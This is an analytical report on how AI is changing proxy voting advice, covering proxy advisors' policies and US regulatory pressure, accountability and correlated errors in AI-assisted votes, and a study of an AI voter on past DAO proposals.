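The benchmark policy was still in use in 2026, and applying it can involve considerable judgment. *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (Kelly, Ballabio and colleagues, 2026), Glass Lewis's account of the British season, reports that a third of companies in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized firms, missed a target of 40% women on the board. Glass Lewis made only 18 recommendations to vote against because of those shortfalls. An AI agent told to oppose every board below 40% would probably oppose several times as many. To get results like Glass Lewis's, the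 investor would have to write down the exceptions.

Other recent changes make that harder. ISS's switch to case-by-case decisions for 2026 also covers proposals on human rights and political contributions. BlackRock changed phrases such as "we may vote against" in its guidelines to "we may not support". People can apply such wording, but Lee and Souther's AI matched ISS less often on case-by-case guidelines.

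Proxy advisors used AI mainly to extract information, classify it and produce scores, according to *Proxy Advisors Under Artificial Intelligence* (Iwasaki, 2025), which draws on a 2023 report by the European Union's markets regulator. Their use may have grown since then, given how much AI has improved. Even a score can decide a vote if the analyst who writes the recommendation rarely questions it.

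Glass Lewis's merger with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analysis to financial institutions, closed on September 23, 2026, and should take this further. According to Dina, the merged company plans a single platform for investment analysis, sustainability data, governance research, talks with companies and voting, which investors now often handle in separate systems. The platform is still a plan, and the companies' claims about its convenience and depth of data don't establish that it will give better voting advice.

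### The pressure on investors to leave

Investors have had reasons to drop proxy advisors that have little to do with how good AI is. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order accusing the advisors of using their power to advance "radical politically-motivated agendas". Daly lists four matters it asks the SEC's chairman to consider:

- whether proxy advisors should have to register as investment advisers;
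- whether they should disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest;
- when investment advisers that use the same proxy advisor count as a "group" that must disclose its holdings;
- whether an investment adviser breaches its fiduciary duty by following a proxy advisor's recommendations on non-financial goals.

The last two put the advisors' customers at legal risk, so a fund manager could want to leave ISS even if it thought ISS's research was excellent. But the order can't fully explain JPMorgan's decision, because JPMorgan had hidden the recommendations from its staff months earlier. JPMorgan says it wanted to reduce the perception that outsiders had undue influence on its votes, a criticism that politicians had been making for years.

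Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes the other legal actions. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly began investigating both advisors in November 2025 for unfair methods of competition. Since late 2025, Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have sued ISS, alleging that it put sustainability ahead of investors' returns. As of August 2026, no court had ruled on whether the allegations were true.

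When the Justice Department withdrew its 1987 letter to ISS that month, it cited market concentration as well as ISS's consulting. *US Justice Department raises antitrust concerns over proxy advisers* (Godoy, 2026) also reported its concern about consolidation. The withdrawal was not an enforcement action, and the department did not find that ISS had broken the law. The department also said that voting on an advisor's recommendation does not by itself raise competition concerns. This should reassure investors who worry that following ISS could look like collusion, although it doesn't settle the SEC's separate question about groups.

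Asset managers that vote in-house still face some legal risk. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they had used their votes to press companies to produce less coal. The states did not sue the proxy advisors in that case.

The dispute that most directly affects ISS's clients is over their voting data. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe* that the SEC asked a federal court in September 2026 to make ISS hand over detailed client data. ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026) says the demand covers millions of lines of data on clients' votes. ISS argues that the demand violates the Constitution and fears political retaliation. The judge seemed reluctant to block the subpoena, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears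 SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*.

Such records could help show how many investors besides mutual funds follow ISS, which public filings don't reveal. But the case also shows clients that a vendor holding thousands of investors' votes is a convenient target for a subpoena. The SEC would have to approach investors with their own systems one at a time to get the same information.

### Who is responsible for an AI-assisted vote

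Daly has promoted AI as an alternative to proxy advisors. In his January 2026 speech, which gave his own views and not the SEC's, he imagined an agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, assesses them against an investment adviser's "expressed values" and recommends votes "pretty much, for free". He called this a near-term reality, but said that someone has to train the agent and review its output, and that its use has to be transparent, open to audit and consistent with the adviser's fiduciary duty.

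Under those conditions, the investment adviser remains responsible for the vote, as it does when it follows a proxy advisor's recommendation. Nothing in Daly's speech suggests that an adviser could shift its duty to the company that built the AI.

Review makes the service more expensive than it sounds. If a person spent five minutes on each of the average US fund's 1,504 ballot items, checking them all would take about 125 hours, or three working weeks. An adviser could save time by checking only contested items, but then it would have to trust the system to identify them. Daly himself pointed out how much effort it takes to override proxy advisors' recommendations when they are the default, and an AI agent's pre-populated ballot would be just as easy to leave alone.

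In July 2026, Daly again urged managers to reassess how they vote and said his staff were working on policy in this area, according to Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies*. Since December, advisers with passive clients have also had a simpler way to reduce the work because, Almazora reported, the SEC's new guidance lets them agree not to vote.

Knowing who is legally responsible for a vote doesn't reveal who made a mistake. Suppose an AI agent opposes a director for attending only 60% of board meetings, when she actually attended 90%. The error could come from the company's filing, a data supplier, the language model or the agent's instructions. Iwasaki warns that AI can obscure who made a judgment, which would leave the company unsure whom to ask for a correction. To trace the error, an adviser would probably need a record of each step, not just the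 final recommendation.

Iwasaki therefore wants advisors to disclose how they use AI and to give supervisors access to the logic behind the AI's evaluations. He also proposes protecting and paying whistleblowers, since insiders may be the only people who know that someone adjusted a model's weights to please a client. The European Union already requires companies that sell environmental, social and governance ratings to disclose their use of AI. Clarity AI is seeking authorization under that law, which does not cover voting advice. The merged company would then disclose its use of AI in ratings, but might not do so for its voting recommendations.

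### Separate systems with shared parts

JPMorgan's system seems to make its votes more independent. It applies the firm's own guidelines to data collected in-house, and the firm's staff decide how to vote. An investor that robo-votes with ISS relies on ISS for the rules, the data and the decision.

JPMorgan's account of the system doesn't name the language model it uses. If other managers build their systems on the same model or a similar one, those systems may misread the same filings, because even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers would correct these errors only if they went back to the filings.

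Shared data can cause the same problem even when the models differ. Suppose 20 managers, each using a different model, have rules to oppose directors who attend too few meetings, with minimums ranging from 65% to 80%. If they all buy data from a supplier that wrongly lists a director's attendance as 60%, all 20 will oppose her. If each manager's AI read the filing itself, with an independent 2% chance of error, there would probably be no errors.

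The end of Glass Lewis's benchmark policy may diversify its clients' votes less than it appears to. They will no longer share a standard recommendation, but many will still get their research, data and voting platform from one company. Custom policies don't guarantee different votes either. Hu and colleagues found that most automatic ballots cast under custom policies matched the benchmark.

Shared data also gives companies a new group to persuade, the data suppliers. A company that gets a major supplier to change how it measures executive pay could affect many investors' votes at once, including those of investors it has never met.

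Few managers can copy JPMorgan, which has more than 1,000 investment professionals and could afford to build its own research tools. A fund with three analysts is more likely to buy an AI service, for the same reason it now buys proxy advice. In-house AI therefore probably leads to more independent voting decisions among the largest managers, many of which already made their own. Whether AI does the same among smaller investors depends on how many vendors they buy from and whether those vendors use different models and data.

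### AI delegates in online organizations

At JPMorgan, AI output goes through a person before a vote is cast, but a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) could skip that step. DAOs are online organizations that often run financial services on a blockchain, a shared public record. Their members vote on spending and software changes, usually in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, and can often delegate their votes. When a proposal passes, software can carry it out automatically, although some DAOs allow time for objections. An AI delegate could therefore help make a binding decision that nobody reviews.

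*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The voter used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and cast no live votes. It received each proposal with forum discussions, the progress of the vote and market data, and had to choose the option that would maximize the organization's long-term growth.

Its choices matched the actual results 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Capponi and colleagues conclude that it could stand in for an average voter. Their breakdown by type of proposal shows a smaller advantage:

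| Type of proposal | Number | People matched the result | AI matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, asks for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Three or more options, asks for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Three or more options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Together, these figures imply that people matched the result about 88% of the time. The 76.6% is probably lower because it is an average across voters, so someone who voted on five proposals counts as much as someone who voted on hundreds.

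Most of the votes were also easy to predict. On the median proposal, the winning option received 99% of the voting power. Three-quarters of the proposals were simple requests for a change, and if nearly all of them passed, an agent that always voted yes would have done about as well as the AI on them. Capponi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The AI matched the result on only 54.2% of the 156 proposals where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power. On the 118 of these with two options, it matched 58.1%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. These results are also uncertain because the winning option averaged 37% of the recorded voting power across the 156 proposals, which is surprisingly low when most had two options. Abstentions or missing data may have affected the figures.

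Access to the running vote count made little difference overall. Without the count or the discussions, the model still matched 91.7% of results. But the votes were public, so some of the results may have been in its training data.

An AI's choice can also match the result without being a good one. Capponi and colleagues looked at how token prices moved afterward. On two-option proposals that asked for a change, prices rose after 45.9% of the options the AI chose and 45.7% of those that won. These figures had to be close, because the AI picked the winning option 99% of the time. On the 71 proposals in the table's last row, where the AI often disagreed with the result, prices rose after 32% of its choices and 47% of the winning options.

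Some DAOs are experimenting with AI delegates, and members of Arbitrum, one of the eight in the study, have discussed personal voting agents. AI delegates in live use could gain influence quickly because few people vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research in which participation averaged 6.3% and reports that no current DAO limits AI agents' voting power.

Such a limit would need careful design. If people vote 6.3% of a DAO's tokens and a rule caps AI agents at 5% of all tokens, the agents could still cast 44% of the votes (5 ÷ 11.3). Capping their share of the votes cast would restrain them more, but the DAO would first have to know which accounts belong to AI agents.

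AI delegates would do less to help small holders outvote large ones. In the same research, the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2% of the voting power. People who managed proposals also earned abnormal returns of 9.5% around the time they created the proposals, which suggests that they traded on inside knowledge. If they could also predict how a large block of AI delegates would vote, these trades would be less risky.
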